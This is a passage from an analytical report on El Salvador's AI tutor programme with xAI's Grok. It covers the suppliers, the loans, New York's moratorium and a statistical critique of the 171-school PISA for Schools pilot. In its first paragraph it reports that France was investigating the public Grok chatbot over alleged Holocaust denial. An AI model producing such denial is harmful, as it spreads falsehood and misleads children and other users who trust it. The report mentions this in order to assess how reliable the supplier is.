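Another objection to Grok in schools does not depend on the arguments in the last section. Opponents can argue that children tend to believe a tutor, and that a child new to a subject will find it hard to spot a falsehood. A school should therefore choose a supplier with a good record, and Grok's is poor. When the December agreement was announced, France was investigating the chatbot over alleged Holocaust denial, and researchers in the United States had just found thousands of citations to questionable sources in Musk's online encyclopedia, Grokipedia.

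Musk's role adds to the concern. He runs the company that trains the model, and the same group owns the social network where the public uses Grok. Parents who dislike his opinions may worry that they will turn up in history lessons, and even those who agree with him might worry about how a future owner could influence what the tutor teaches.

Supporters can reasonably reply that the tutor and the public chatbot are different products. A tutor that taught only fractions would rarely discuss Auschwitz. But the announcements don't limit the tutor to particular subjects, and nobody has published a test of the version pupils would use. Until somebody does, the public chatbot is the best available, though imperfect, guide to how the tutor might behave.

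The government can address objections to Grok by keeping AI tutors and changing the supplier, and it already names two others, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs. A new supplier would not address the objection that young children should not learn from chatbots at all.

### New York's moratorium

New York City has acted on the more general worry. In September 2026 its public school system, which has about 900,000 pupils, was introducing a one-year moratorium on generative AI tools for pupils through eighth grade, generally up to age 13 or 14. This is according to Bitcoin News, a cryptocurrency site that discussed the city's policy alongside El Salvador's.

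Parents and teachers had raised concerns that pupils could become too dependent on AI. Some researchers use the term "cognitive surrender" for letting software do too much of one's thinking. Mayor Zohran Mamdani presented the decision as part of a wider review of how children use AI. He argued that schools teach children "to challenge assumptions" and that the city should scrutinise AI in the same way.

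| Who or what | New York's rule |
|---|---|
| Pupils through eighth grade | No generative AI tools for one year |
| High school pupils | Regular classes on AI; some may use selected tools under a teacher's supervision |
| Teachers | May use AI for lesson planning and administration |
| AI companion chatbots | Banned in all grades |
| Screens and other technology | Limits on classroom screen time and a broader review |

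The city's rules and their exceptions depend on the user's age and on whether an adult is supervising, so its main concern seems to be children using AI unsupervised rather than AI making mistakes. Concern about mistakes would also be a reason to restrict teachers, since a mistake in a lesson plan reaches the whole class. The ban on companion chatbots, which people typically talk to for company and not for help with a task, suggests a separate worry about children's attachment to software.

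New York's reasoning is weaker against a well-designed tutor than against an ordinary chatbot, because a tutor that withholds the answer makes the pupil think. The moratorium covers both, perhaps because schools can't easily tell whether a tutor will still withhold the answer when a pupil keeps asking for it.

In El Salvador, the average person completes 7.4 years of education, so the same rule, lasting through eighth grade, would keep AI tutors out of the average person's entire schooling. Children now in school will probably stay longer than their parents did, but many will still leave before the age at which New York would let them use AI in class.

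How much pupils lose by waiting also depends on what they have in the meantime. A child with a good teacher and a full set of books loses little in a year without a chatbot, while one who shares a teacher with two other grades might lose more, if the tutor works. But that second child also has fewer adults around to notice the tutor's mistakes, so the possible harm is greater too. New York may be right to be cautious, but that doesn't settle much about whether rural El Salvador should be.

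New York will know more at the end of its one-year moratorium only if someone runs trials in the meantime. El Salvador could have run such a trial, since it has more than 1,000 schools in its programme and thousands still outside it, but neither announcement of the December agreement provides for a comparison group.

### Four questions that could change minds

Part of this dispute is about values. Herrera cannot learn from any test result whether tutors matter more than food prices, and some parents will never want a private company's software to teach their child, however well it teaches. Much of the rest depends on four factual questions.

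| Question | Answer more favourable to the project | Answer less favourable to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Are pupils using Grok? | Widely: xAI has a delivery record to show, and the objections to Grok become urgent | Hardly: supporters can't credit Grok with the programme's results, and its critics are arguing about a future risk |
| Does the programme improve learning? | More than in similar schools without it: critics who call the tutors a distraction should reconsider | No more than in similar schools: supporters lose their main argument, and the World Bank has to explain why a structured programme failed |
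| Is Grok safe for children? | Yes: the case against Grok shrinks to distrust of its owner, while the worry about dependence on AI remains | No: supporters should want another supplier, but the case against AI tutors in general gains little |
| Who controls the tutor and the pupils' data? | The government, with the right to inspect the tutor and replace xAI: fears of dependence on the company lose most of their force | xAI: supporters can't claim that El Salvador designs its own technology, and the World Bank's conditions become hard to enforce |

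Even a clear gain in learning would not show whether the AI tutor helped, because the programme also makes other changes, such as providing new materials and training teachers. If schools with those changes but no tutor improved as much as schools with everything, the programme would have worked, but the teachers' organisations would still have been right about what schools needed. To test the tutor's effect, the government would have to introduce it in some of the schools that already have the rest of the programme and compare them with the others.

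## Which schools have AI tutors, and whether the tutors run on Grok

By autumn 2026, about 1,000 of El Salvador's 5,161 public schools were in the modernisation programme, which includes AI tutors. Nobody has published how many of these schools use Grok. Grok probably has some role, but there is no public evidence that most of the tutors run on it, or that the pilot's pupils used it before their test in June 2026.

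### From ten schools to 1,000

| Date | Event | Schools in the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The modernisation programme begins | 10 |
| About mid-2025 | The pilot begins | 171 |
| Mid-November 2025 | Education minister Karla Trigueros says AI will enter classrooms in 2026 | No new figure |
| 11 December 2025 | xAI and the government announce the December agreement | No new figure |
| 31 March 2026 | The World Bank approves the AprendES loan | No new figure |
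| June 2026 | Pupils in the pilot take PISA for Schools | 171 |
| 5 September 2026 | Bukele publicises the pilot's results | More than 1,000 |
| 12 October 2026 | Latest count, in Estrategia & Negocios | About 1,000 |

Bukele wrote in a message of 5 September, which SmokingJoe reposted, that the pilot had been in 171 schools "for just over a year". That puts its start in about July or August 2025, four or five months before the December agreement, so the pilot can't have originated with the agreement.

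The AI tutors may have arrived later than the rest of the pilot. In November 2025, some months into the pilot, Trigueros told the Legislative Assembly that AI would enter public classrooms the following year. She may have meant classrooms across the country. But if no public school had AI tutors yet, the pilot schools must have started with other parts of the programme, such as new materials and support for teachers, and received the tutors in 2026, after the deal with xAI. Bukele's message is consistent with either account, because he gave a date for the pilot but not for the tutors.

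Even on the second account, Grok had little time to affect the June test, which came only six months after the agreement. Schools were on their long holiday for part of that time.

By Bukele's account, the programme grew from 171 schools to more than 1,000 after the June test, or roughly 260 to 370 new schools a month, depending on when in June the count starts. At that pace, it would have added at least another 300 schools by 12 October, so either the October figure is a round number or growth had slowed sharply. There seems to be no public list of the schools, so outsiders can't check the total or find out how many are small and rural.

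### What arrived at Los Toles

One school in the programme is in Los Toles, a canton in the western department of Ahuachapán. Bukele opened the rebuilt school on 15 September 2026. It has more than 500 pupils, according to Diario La Página's *Más de 500 estudiantes se benefician con nuevo centro escolar en Ahuachapán* (2026).

The AI tutors were a small part of what the government delivered at the new school. Diario La Página's *Nayib Bukele anuncia tutores con inteligencia artificial para nueva escuela* (2026) lists renovated classrooms, a dining room, a kitchen, play areas, rooms for the youngest children, adapted toilets, teaching materials, a collection of books and the new curriculum. The project also included a new road.

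Bukele announced that the school would have internet, computers and AI tutors from that day, but he also asked the education minister to install the technology immediately, so evidently not all of it was in place. If the government counts a school from the day of such an announcement, it could have included Los Toles in its total before any pupil there had used a tutor. Some of the 1,000 schools may likewise have been counted before their pupils used one. The newspaper's account doesn't name the tutor's supplier.

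Los Toles is also not typical. It is about six times the size of the median rural public school, which has 84 pupils. At least 860 of the 1,000 schools in the programme must have joined without a full rebuild, because in October the teachers' organisation Bases Magisteriales counted only 140 rebuilt schools that the government had handed over.

### The three suppliers

El Salvador in English named Grok, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs as partners in developing the AI tools, but didn't explain how they divide the work. Kira is a Californian company with about 50 employees, and I Hate Flying Bugs is a South Korean education company.

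Each may supply its own tutor to different schools, or Grok may provide the language model while the other two provide the lessons, exercises and teachers' screens around it. Many education companies build their products on another company's model. In that case, a pupil could open Kira's software and talk to Grok without knowing it. The report describes the tools as still in development, so the version with Grok may not be finished.

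Kira has published the most about its work in the country. In *Welcome Laura Hincapié, General Manager, Latin America*, the new manager looked forward to seeing "how Kira lands in real classrooms" in El Salvador. *LATAM General Manager*, Kira's advert for what appears to be the same post, describes the work as loading a country's curriculum into the platform, connecting the platform to existing school systems, training teachers and setting up dashboards. It mentions education ministries as partners but doesn't name a country.

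The only school count for any supplier comes from another job advert, Kira's *Implementation Specialist, El Salvador*, which appears to date from about June 2026. Kira was then in 18 schools and planned to reach 600 within 6 to 12 months.

| | Grok | Kira Learning | I Hate Flying Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | Not public | 18 in about June 2026, with 600 planned | Not public |
| In use since | Not public | June 2026 at the latest | Not public |
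| What it supplies | A tutor, according to the December announcements | A teaching platform, with training and support | Not public |
| Grades and subjects | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Underlying model | Grok, version not public | Not public | Not public |

Kira's figures give a rough idea of how many schools the other two could be in. If all 18 of Kira's schools belonged to the pilot, they made up about a tenth of it, so at least 153 pilot schools had another supplier's tutor or none. If Kira then grew at the fastest pace in its plan, about 97 schools a month, it would have been in roughly 300 by early September, leaving some 700 schools in the programme without it. Grok or I Hate Flying Bugs could be in all of those, or many could still be waiting for a tutor.

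The same advert suggests that xAI may not be the only supplier. The December agreement was to bring Grok to every public school, but six months later another company, Kira, was preparing to serve more than a tenth of them. If Kira's software doesn't use Grok, either some schools will have two tutors or xAI will supply fewer schools than it announced.

### What Musk and Bukele wrote

Musk made the most direct statement that pupils use Grok when he commented "Grok providing schooling in El Salvador" on the Jen Kha interview. Martínez reported that Bukele replied on 30 August 2026, promising "great news on this in a week". Bukele published the pilot's results six days later.

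In his message of 5 September, Bukele credited "tutors with Artificial Intelligence" and didn't name Grok or xAI. Together, the messages suggest that Grok was behind the results, but "This" may have meant AI in Salvadoran schools generally. Bukele may also have wanted to advertise his news to Musk's very large audience, and not wanted to correct him about the supplier.

If the pilot schools had been using Grok, it is odd that Bukele left it out when he announced their results. xAI wanted a national school system that it could show to other governments, and scores that Bukele compared with Sweden's would have been good publicity. Two days later, he answered his critics in a series of posts. Carranza (2026) reported in *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* that he attributed the results to several parts of the pilot, including infrastructure, connectivity and teacher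 training, and not to AI tutors alone.

Musk runs xAI and should know whether schools use its product, so his present-tense comment is some evidence that they do. But he was briefly endorsing someone else's remark and didn't say how many schools or pupils use it.

Grok is therefore probably in use in at least some schools, or about to be. Many readers will have concluded from the exchange that Grok taught the pilot's pupils, which is a much stronger claim. The government could settle the matter by publishing each school's supplier and model, and the date its pupils first logged in.

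### Different targets for different projects

| Project | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| December agreement | More than 5,000 schools and one million pupils | December 2027 |
| Modernisation programme | All public schools | About March 2028 |
| World Bank-backed reform | About 500,000 pupils | 2031, when the government programme ends |
| Kira's expansion | 600 schools | About December 2026 to June 2027 |

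The first two deadlines are about three months apart, but the Salvadoran school year ends in November, so xAI would have to reach the last schools during the 2027 school year, while the government could leave them until the start of the next one.

From September 2026, the programme would have to add about 230 schools a month to reach every school by March 2028, or about 277 a month to do so by December 2027. It grew about that fast in the summer, if Bukele's figures are right, but most of the remaining schools will be harder to equip than the first ones.

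Bukele has already set a date for reaching every school, but he accepts that the expansion may not go as well as the pilot. He called the first 171 schools a "proof of concept", according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Expands AI Education Program to More Than 1,000 Schools*, and acknowledged that schools differ in infrastructure, connectivity and community problems. National assessments are supposed to show whether the gains are spreading. If they aren't, Bukele said, the authorities will look for the reasons and make adjustments.

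The pupil targets differ more than the deadlines. The World Bank-backed reform's target of 500,000 pupils is about 44% of public enrolment. AprendES covers grades 2 to 11, which leaves out mainly the youngest children, so those ten grades should contain well over half of all pupils. The reform's target therefore seems either to cover fewer schools than xAI's or to include only pupils who receive certain services. About 2,300 average-sized schools would be enough to reach 500,000 pupils, so the reform could meet its target while more than half of the country's schools had no tutor.

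### Who pays for everything around the tutor

Much of the money for devices, connections and teacher support comes from loans. The World Bank and CAF are together lending up to about $601 million. The Inter-American Development Bank also supports the wider reform, according to El Salvador in English.

| Need | AprendES loan, 501 million dollars | CAF loan, up to 100 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
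| Devices | Working devices | Tablets and computers |
| Connectivity | Internet connections and digital platforms | Digital infrastructure |
| Teachers | Structured teaching, with support from principals | Teaching skills, supervision and advice |
| Pupils who are behind | Remedial programme in reading and mathematics | Narrowing gaps in basic skills |
| Buildings | Not mentioned | School facilities and the "Two Schools a Day" building programme |
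| xAI or Grok | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The entries for AprendES come from the World Bank's (2026) announcement, and those for the CAF loan come from Dinero. Both texts are short and neither names an AI supplier, so they are weak evidence about whether loan money will reach xAI. In them, both lenders describe their projects without mentioning the December agreement.

AprendES is El Salvador's first Program-for-Results loan from the World Bank. The bank and the government agree on results and attach a sum of money to each. The education ministry carries out the programme, and the bank pays each sum after someone checks that the result has been achieved. An ordinary project loan instead finances particular purchases, such as 10,000 tablets.

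Suppose the ministry would earn 10 million dollars of the loan once 60% of third graders could read and understand a short text. (These numbers are invented.) It would earn the money at 60% whether the pupils had used Grok, Kira or printed worksheets, but not at 55%, however many AI tutors it had installed. Some of the real payments depend on effective use of technology and on stronger institutions, so the ministry couldn't earn the whole loan with worksheets. But the World Bank's announcement doesn't tie any payment to a particular company's product.

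This gives the government a reason to care about learning as well as the number of schools reached, but the ministry may also have to spend money before the bank pays. The Legislative Assembly ratified the loan with 56 votes, according to Dinero's *Assembly approves over US$501 million to modernize education system with technology*.

The loan covers less than half of the programme's cost. Early Warning System's *Accelerate Learning in El Salvador with Digital Innovation*, an entry in a database of development bank projects, lists a total cost of 1,065 million dollars, so about 564 million must come from elsewhere. The total is about 355 dollars per pupil per year for 500,000 pupils over the six calendar years from 2026 to 2031.

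At xAI's list prices, typed tutoring with Grok would cost between $1.80 and $67.20 per pupil per year under the assumptions used earlier, or 0.5% to 19% of the programme's cost per pupil. The model may therefore be one of the cheaper parts of the reform, and the government would still pay most of the cost even if xAI supplied Grok for free.

Teacher training in the CAF project looks limited. It is meant to benefit 2,000 teachers, about 4% of those in public schools. The ministry separately promised to train 46,000, and expanding to every school depends much more on that promise than on the CAF money.

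### What happens in a lesson

Detailed reporting from inside the classrooms is scarce. Most descriptions come from officials, lenders and suppliers, who agree that the tutor supplements ordinary lessons. *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026) describes a combination of traditional classes and a digital platform.

In a mathematics lesson, the teacher might explain how to subtract with borrowing and have the class practise on tablets. A child who keeps making the same mistake can ask the tutor for another explanation without waiting for the teacher, while one who has finished can move on to harder problems. This frees the teacher to help pupils who are still stuck after using the tutor. There is no public information on how often classes do this, for how many minutes, or whether each child has a device.

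Teachers have to log in and out of the platform. Bukele says teacher attendance in the pilot schools rose from 76% to 97% while the programme was being introduced (El Salvador in English, *El Salvador’s AI Education Pilot Coincides With Teacher Attendance Rising*, 2026). In a five-day week, each class would have its teacher for about one more day. The login works as a time clock, so this benefit might not require AI.

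If schools recorded attendance on paper before the platform arrived, some of the increase in recorded attendance could come from the change in method. A login shows only that someone used the teacher's account, not that the teacher taught. Bukele himself acknowledged that the data don't show that AI caused the increase.

Kira's schools also have human tutors. Its advert for an implementation specialist mentions in-person and remote tutors, whose managers coordinate with Kira. This fits the ministry's search for in-person tutors in September 2026. It is unclear how many human tutors there are or how many pupils each one helps, but they complicate the argument that software makes individual teaching cheap. If the AI tutor works well only with a person nearby, the government will have to pay many more people as the programme spreads.

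Kira also has local content editors, and its specialist must report any errors in the material to them. At least some of what pupils see therefore seems to be lesson content that people can check and correct, rather than text a model generates during the conversation.

The specialist's other duties suggest what goes wrong. The specialist must fix problems with Android and Apple devices, Wi-Fi and user accounts, answer requests for help on WhatsApp, and coach teachers and pupils to solve such problems themselves. According to the advert, the job includes school visits every day. One specialist visiting one school a day would need 120 school weeks, or about three school years, to see all 600 schools once. Kira would need to hire several more specialists or rely on schools to manage mostly on their own, which would be hardest for a rural school whose six teachers already each teach several grades.

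## What the 171-school pilot shows about learning

In June 2026, 1,198 pupils at the 171 pilot schools took PISA for Schools. On average, they reportedly did about as well as German and Swedish pupils did in PISA 2022, although El Salvador's national average is among the lowest in PISA. This is weak evidence that the modernisation programme works, because nobody seems to have published the schools' earlier scores, results from similar schools outside the pilot, or an account of how each school chose the pupils it tested.

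### The missing scores

The pilot seems to have no public scores in any subject, only descriptions, and these differ. Carranza reported Bukele as saying that the pupils were comparable with those in Germany and Sweden in reading, mathematics and science. El Salvador in English (2026) reported a match only in several areas. Miriam Preckler, director of education at the development bank CAF, said at the ministry's presentation that pupils had matched Germany and beaten it in some areas. El Salvador in English reported that she thought the results in mathematics and reading were particularly good.

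All three descriptions could be accurate, for example if the pilot schools beat Germany in mathematics and fell slightly short in science. "Comparable" is also vague and could describe a gap of five points or thirty. In PISA 2022, Germany averaged 475 in mathematics and Sweden 482, so the pilot's average was presumably near 480.

The 2022 PISA averages used for comparison were the latest available when Bukele announced the results on 5 September, three days before the OECD released the PISA 2025 scores. They are, if anything, harder to match than the 2025 averages. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, the average across OECD countries fell by about 14 points in reading and nine in mathematics between 2022 and 2025, and didn't change in science.

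The assessment was only partly independent, although supporters stress its independence. The OECD designed the test, but El Salvador's education ministry is the accredited provider, so the institution responsible for the reform also helped test it. CAF and the World Bank, which publicised the results, are both lending money for the reform. The World Bank approved its loan in March, about three months before the pupils took the test. The lending was therefore not a reward for the scores, although Minero's article presents international funding as a consequence of them.

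Tanja Vujicic manages PISA for Schools at the OECD, which has no loan at stake. She presented the results at a school in San Salvador on 8 September. Diario La Página's *PISA for Schools destaca resultados excepcionales de 171 centros educativos salvadoreños* (2026) reports that she congratulated the country and contrasted the schools' results with the decline elsewhere. But one round of testing can't show whether the pilot schools were improving or declining. The contrast makes more sense for the national PISA results, which the OECD released the same day.

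### El Salvador's national scores

The national results show roughly how far the pilot schools were above the rest of the country. *¿Cómo le fue a la región?*, a note by Arias Ortiz, Giambruno and colleagues for the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), gives the 2025 scores. The 2022 mathematics score comes from Centroamérica 360's *Guatemala y El Salvador con los niveles mas bajo en conocimiento*. The other two 2022 scores below are the 2025 scores minus the reported gains, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

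| Subject | El Salvador, 2022 | El Salvador, 2025 | OECD average, 2025 | Gap in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 373 | 385 | 482 | 97 |
| Reading | 364 | 366 | 461 | 95 |
| Mathematics | 343 | 346 | 463 | 117 |

El Salvador in English swaps the mathematics and science scores, giving 385 for mathematics and 346 for science. The OECD's table has 385 for science. The article also reports a three-point gain in mathematics, but a rise from 343 to 385 would be 42 points. The swap makes El Salvador's weakest subject look like its strongest and shrinks the mathematics gap with Germany by 39 points.

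These scores are poor, but not as poor as some critics think. In Diario Co Latino's *QUÉ CONSIDERACIONES DEBEMOS ESTIMAR DE LOS RESULTADOS DE LA PRUEBA PISA* (2026), the educator Luis Arnoldo Colato Hernández calls them disastrous and ranks El Salvador third from last among 91 participants. The OECD's science table puts it 74th, with 17 systems below it, and at least three countries (Guatemala, Paraguay and the Dominican Republic) scored lower in both reading and mathematics. Colato Hernández is right about the level, though, because the average Salvadoran pupil scored 25 points below the 410 in science that the OECD treats as the baseline for using scientific knowledge in everyday life.

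El Salvador compares better with other participating systems on the trend in its scores than on their level. Its reading and mathematics scores held steady. According to El Salvador in English, reading scores fell in all but 13 systems and mathematics scores in all but 14.

Education minister Karla Trigueros credited reforms that include digital devices and AI. Devices may have helped, but AI is very unlikely to have, because she had said earlier that it was not due in classrooms until 2026. The pilot, which covered about 3% of public schools, was also too new and too small to have had much effect on the national average.

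PISA 2025 also included a new test of solving problems with computational tools, in which pupils could learn from tutorials and feedback as they worked. Learning from an AI tutor requires fairly similar skills. El Salvador scored 401, against an OECD average of 500. The IDB note lists five Latin American countries where most pupils did better on this test than their other scores would predict, and El Salvador is not one of them. So there is no sign that Salvadoran pupils are unusually good at learning from software.

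### Six years of learning in under one

If the pilot pupils started at the Salvadoran average and the programme brought them up to the German level, they would have closed a gap of 129 points in mathematics (475 − 346). Arias Ortiz and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 20 points are worth about a year of learning, so the gap equals about 6.5 years.

The pilot had much less time than that. It began around July or August 2025, and the pupils took the test 10 or 11 months later, with the long school holiday in between. If the AI tutors arrived only in 2026, pupils had used them for no more than about five months by the time of the test.

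The pupils would also have grown a year older, and an average pupil gains about 20 points in a year anyway. To match German 15-year-olds, they would have needed to gain about 149 points, or seven and a half years of learning, in less than one year. That would be several times the gain that controlled trials of tutoring in schools usually find.

The OECD warns against applying the 20-point rule mechanically to gaps between countries. Children in different countries may learn at different speeds, and part of the gap may already exist when they start school. The rule is more reliable for estimating how much a 15-year-old can gain in one year, and the argument here depends mainly on that estimate. If pupils in El Salvador normally gain fewer than 20 points a year, their learning would have to speed up even more.

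Even a programme that doubled the speed of learning for a full year, which would be a major success, would add only about 20 points. The other 109 points, about five sixths of the gap, would need another explanation. Either the tested pupils were already far ahead of the national average when the pilot began, or the published comparison is wrong in some way. The first explanation is much more likely.

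This is to be expected from a test of 15-year-olds. The OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* explains that PISA reflects what pupils have learned up to that age, not the effect of one policy. The same applies to PISA for Schools. The pilot pupils had learned nearly everything they knew in June 2026 at home or in ordinary lessons before the programme reached them.

Much of the press coverage nevertheless presented the pupils' level of attainment as a gain. Gómez Villegas (2026), in *171 escuelas públicas de El Salvador alcanzan en un año niveles educativos*, writes that the schools reached Swedish and German levels "en un año" (in a year). Bukele's original message, which SmokingJoe reposted, more cautiously called the scores "the results of our pilot program", which could mean either what the programme achieved or simply how its pupils did.

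### Seven pupils per school

The pilot tested 1,198 pupils across 171 schools, an average of about 7 per school. At the test's usual minimum of 42 per school, the sample would have been 7,182 pupils.

Whether testing seven pupils at a school is a concern depends on the school's size. If a school has twelve year groups of equal size, the median rural school, with 84 pupils, has seven in each and could have tested all its 15-year-olds. The average urban school, with 442 pupils, has about 37 in each, so someone would have had to choose about a fifth of them to test.

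There seems to be no public account of how schools chose which pupils to test. They may have drawn names by lot, asked for volunteers or picked their best pupils. Pupils who volunteer for a long test in three subjects are probably better students than their average classmate, so using volunteers could bias the result even if nobody intended it.

If schools chose pupils by lot, the small number per school isn't a serious problem for the overall average. Suppose the standard deviation, which measures the spread of scores, is 75 points. This is a guess for El Salvador; in the OECD's science results, the smallest is Cambodia's 63, and some countries exceed 105. The average of 1,198 pupils across 171 schools would then be accurate to within about seven points either way, which is enough to distinguish El Salvador's average from Germany's. A single school's result would be accurate only to within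 about 46 points, making it nearly useless for ranking schools or finding out which ones the programme had helped.

If schools did not draw lots, the bias could be very large. Across OECD countries, 69% of the variation in science scores is between pupils in the same school, and 31% is between schools. If the split is the same in El Salvador, then with an overall standard deviation of 75 points, the standard deviation would be about 62 points among pupils within a school and about 42 among school averages.

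| Who took the test | Assumption | Points above the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils drawn by lot, in better schools | Schools one standard deviation above average | 42 |
| The best pupils, in average schools | The best fifth in each school | 87 |
| The best pupils, in better schools | Both | 129 |

The last figure equals the mathematics gap with Germany only by coincidence. It is an extreme case, because a school can't identify its best fifth perfectly and many small schools would have had nobody to leave out. But the table shows that selection alone could produce a result this large, even if the programme taught pupils nothing. It also suggests that how schools chose their pupils could matter more than how the government chose the schools, which has had most of the attention.

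If the seven pupils really were chosen at random, whole public schools in El Salvador are performing at about the German level. That would be remarkable even if the schools were already that good before the pilot, and researchers would want to visit them. The government could show whether the choice was random by publishing, for each school, the number of 15-year-olds, the number it tested and how it chose them.

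### Better-equipped schools

El Salvador in English describes the pilot schools as ordinary public ones, in towns and in the countryside, with Salvadoran teachers. But the government picked them for their facilities and willingness, which could have favored schools with higher scores even though it didn't look at scores. A school with reliable internet is more likely to be in a town, where parents tend to have more schooling and more money. A principal who volunteers for a demanding reform probably runs a better school than one who doesn't.

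There seems to be no public baseline test of the 171 schools from before the programme began, and no comparison group of similar schools. The national average isn't a substitute, because it includes schools with no internet and schools whose principals did not volunteer. Scores from Sweden and Germany are even less suitable. They set a standard, but they can't be used to estimate how the 171 schools would have done without the programme.

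The programme's estimated effect depends heavily on the baseline. In each of these invented cases, the pilot schools score 475 in June 2026, and similar schools without the programme gain 20 points over the year.

| Pilot schools a year earlier | Their gain | Gain due to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 465 | 10 points | −10 points: it did harm |
| 455 | 20 points | None |
| 445 | 30 points | 10 points, or half a year of learning |
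| 435 | 40 points | 20 points, or a year of learning |

The published result fits all four, so it doesn't show whether the reform slowed pupils' learning or doubled its speed.

### Everything changed at once

Even a proper baseline would not separate the AI tutors' effect from that of the other changes, each of which could raise scores on its own.

| Change | How it could raise scores without AI |
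|---|---|
| Training and support for teachers | Better explanations and better use of lesson time |
| New teaching materials | Lessons in a sensible order, with enough exercises |
| Continuous assessment | Teachers find out sooner who is behind, and pupils get practice at taking tests |
| Devices and internet | Pupils become used to reading and answering questions on a screen |
| Classroom monitoring | Teachers prepare more carefully when somebody may be watching |
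| Support for school administrators | Fewer lost lessons and quicker repairs |
| Teachers log in and out | Teachers are in school more often |

If teacher attendance rose from 76% to 97%, as reported, pupils had a teacher for 42 more days in a 200-day school year.

If pupils normally gain 20 points in a year when their teachers are present 76% of the time, and learning is proportional to teacher attendance, then raising attendance to 97% would add five or six points. That is little of the 129-point gap with Germany, but it is substantial compared with what a good tutor might plausibly add in a year. If a trial found a ten-point gain, better teacher attendance could account for half of it.

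Bukele argues that better attendance counts as part of the programme's effect, according to El Salvador in English. That is reasonable for deciding whether to expand the whole programme, but it doesn't help decide whether to buy AI tutors, since a simple time clock might improve attendance as much.

The parts may also depend on each other. A tutor may be useless without a teacher trained to know when to send pupils to it, and the training may achieve more when the tutor can take over some of the practice. AI's share of the gain would then depend on what else the school has, so the figure for a well-equipped pilot school might not apply to a rural school with six teachers and a weak connection.

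All 171 schools were supposed to get the whole package, so researchers can learn little about any one part by comparing them. They could learn something if some schools received their tutors months before others, or had devices that rarely worked. But schools that got their tutors early probably also had the best connections and the keenest staff, so selection would bias that comparison too.

### Bukele's reply to his critics

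In his posts of 7 September, Bukele wrote that the results don't represent the national average and that "we never claimed" they did. He accepted that the 171 schools were not a representative sample and that the scores don't prove that every Salvadoran school has changed. Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged a selection effect.

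His denial is fair. The message of 5 September refers to "the participating students" and to a pilot in 171 schools. But it doesn't mention how the government picked those schools, and a reader who saw only the names of Sweden and Germany could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. *PISA vs. PISA for Schools* (Alas, 2026), published four days after the announcement, is entirely about how the two tests differ. The World Bank had given the main caveat from the start, that the results did not yet describe the whole school system.

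Bukele's best argument is that the government can reproduce the conditions that made the pilot schools suitable by installing internet, repairing buildings, training teachers and supplying the same technology. If those conditions caused the high scores, the selection effect supports the reform, because other schools would improve once they had the same conditions.

The argument works for some of the conditions but not others. A ministry can install routers, but it can't make a community enthusiastic or ensure that pupils' parents finished secondary school. If the pilot schools scored well because of who their pupils were, new equipment elsewhere would not bring the same scores. Bukele's reply also concerns the choice of schools. It doesn't seem to have been followed by the schools' earlier scores or an explanation of how they chose their seven pupils, which are the two most important pieces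 of missing information.

He also concludes that ordinary Salvadoran children can reach results that people once thought impossible for them. This is true, but it was clear without the pilot. With a national average of 346 in mathematics and a standard deviation of 75, about 4% of Salvadoran pupils would already score above the German average. It is harder to show that the programme can bring many more children up to that level, and so far the only evidence is the test that can't separate the programme's effect from the pupils' earlier learning.

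Critics have sometimes overreached too, because a selection effect doesn't show that the programme failed. The pilot's result is consistent with the programme having worked well or having done nothing. Anyone who already thought that structured teaching with good materials usually helps has reason to be only slightly more confident after the pilot.

### What would settle the matter

The quickest step would be for the government to publish the data it already has. With the scores in each subject, the number of pupils tested in each school and the schools' earlier results on any national test, researchers could answer several of the questions above within days. They could also compare the pilot schools with schools in the PISA 2025 sample, matched on location, equipment and family background. This wouldn't remove the effect of willingness to take part, but it would show how much of the gap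 remained after accounting for those other differences.

El Salvador in English reported that Bukele plans to judge the expansion by national assessments. These are useful only if schools have scores from before they join as well as after. The next thousand schools will on average be poorer and worse connected than the first, so they will probably score lower even if the programme helps them a lot. Without earlier scores, the government could mistake a success for a failure, or the reverse.

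A randomised expansion would be much better, and it need not slow anything down. The government can't equip more than 4,000 remaining schools at once, so some have to wait. It could let a lottery decide which ones:

1. Choose 600 schools that are ready for the programme and not yet in it.
2. Test 20 pupils in each.
3. Draw lots. Half the schools start at the beginning of the 2027 school year, and the other half a year later.
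4. Test the same grades in all 600 schools at the end of 2027, before the second half joins.
5. Compare the two groups.

Since chance alone decided which schools started first, the groups should be alike in everything else, including enthusiasm. With the spread of scores assumed above, 300 schools in each group would give about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of ten points, or half a year of learning. Using the scores from before the lottery would raise that chance. Every school would still have the programme by about March 2028, Bukele's deadline.

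To find out what the AI tutors add, the ministry could include a third group of 300 schools that get everything except the tutors. The trial would use 900 schools, less than a quarter of those outside the programme in September. It would cost very little compared with the education budget of more than three billion dollars a year that the government announced at the time of the pilot's results, according to Gómez Villegas.

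Politics may be a bigger obstacle to a trial than money. The president has already compared the pilot with Sweden, so he has little to gain from a trial that might find an improvement of only five points. The World Bank is in a better position to insist on one because its loan pays for results, and it will need to know whether better scores come from the programme or from the choice of schools.

The government has also promised broader testing. Periódico Equilibrium's *Todas las escuelas del país participarán en programa PISA en 2028* (2026) reports in its headline that every school in the country will take part in PISA in 2028. The article confuses the pilot's test with PISA 2022, and the next international round of PISA is due in 2029, so the planned test is probably PISA for Schools. Testing every school would at least end the argument about which schools took part, provided each school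 tests all its 15-year-olds or selects them at random.

But 2028 is late, because if the expansion goes to plan, every public school will be in the programme by March of that year, leaving none outside it for comparison. Researchers could still compare schools that joined early with schools that joined late, but unless a lottery decided the order, the early schools would again be the ones with the best connections and the most willing staff.

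## What controlled trials of AI tutors have found

A randomised trial can measure what a tutor adds because it has a randomly chosen comparison group, which the pilot lacked. Trials in other countries can't show what happened in the 171 schools, but they give an idea of how much an AI tutor usually helps.

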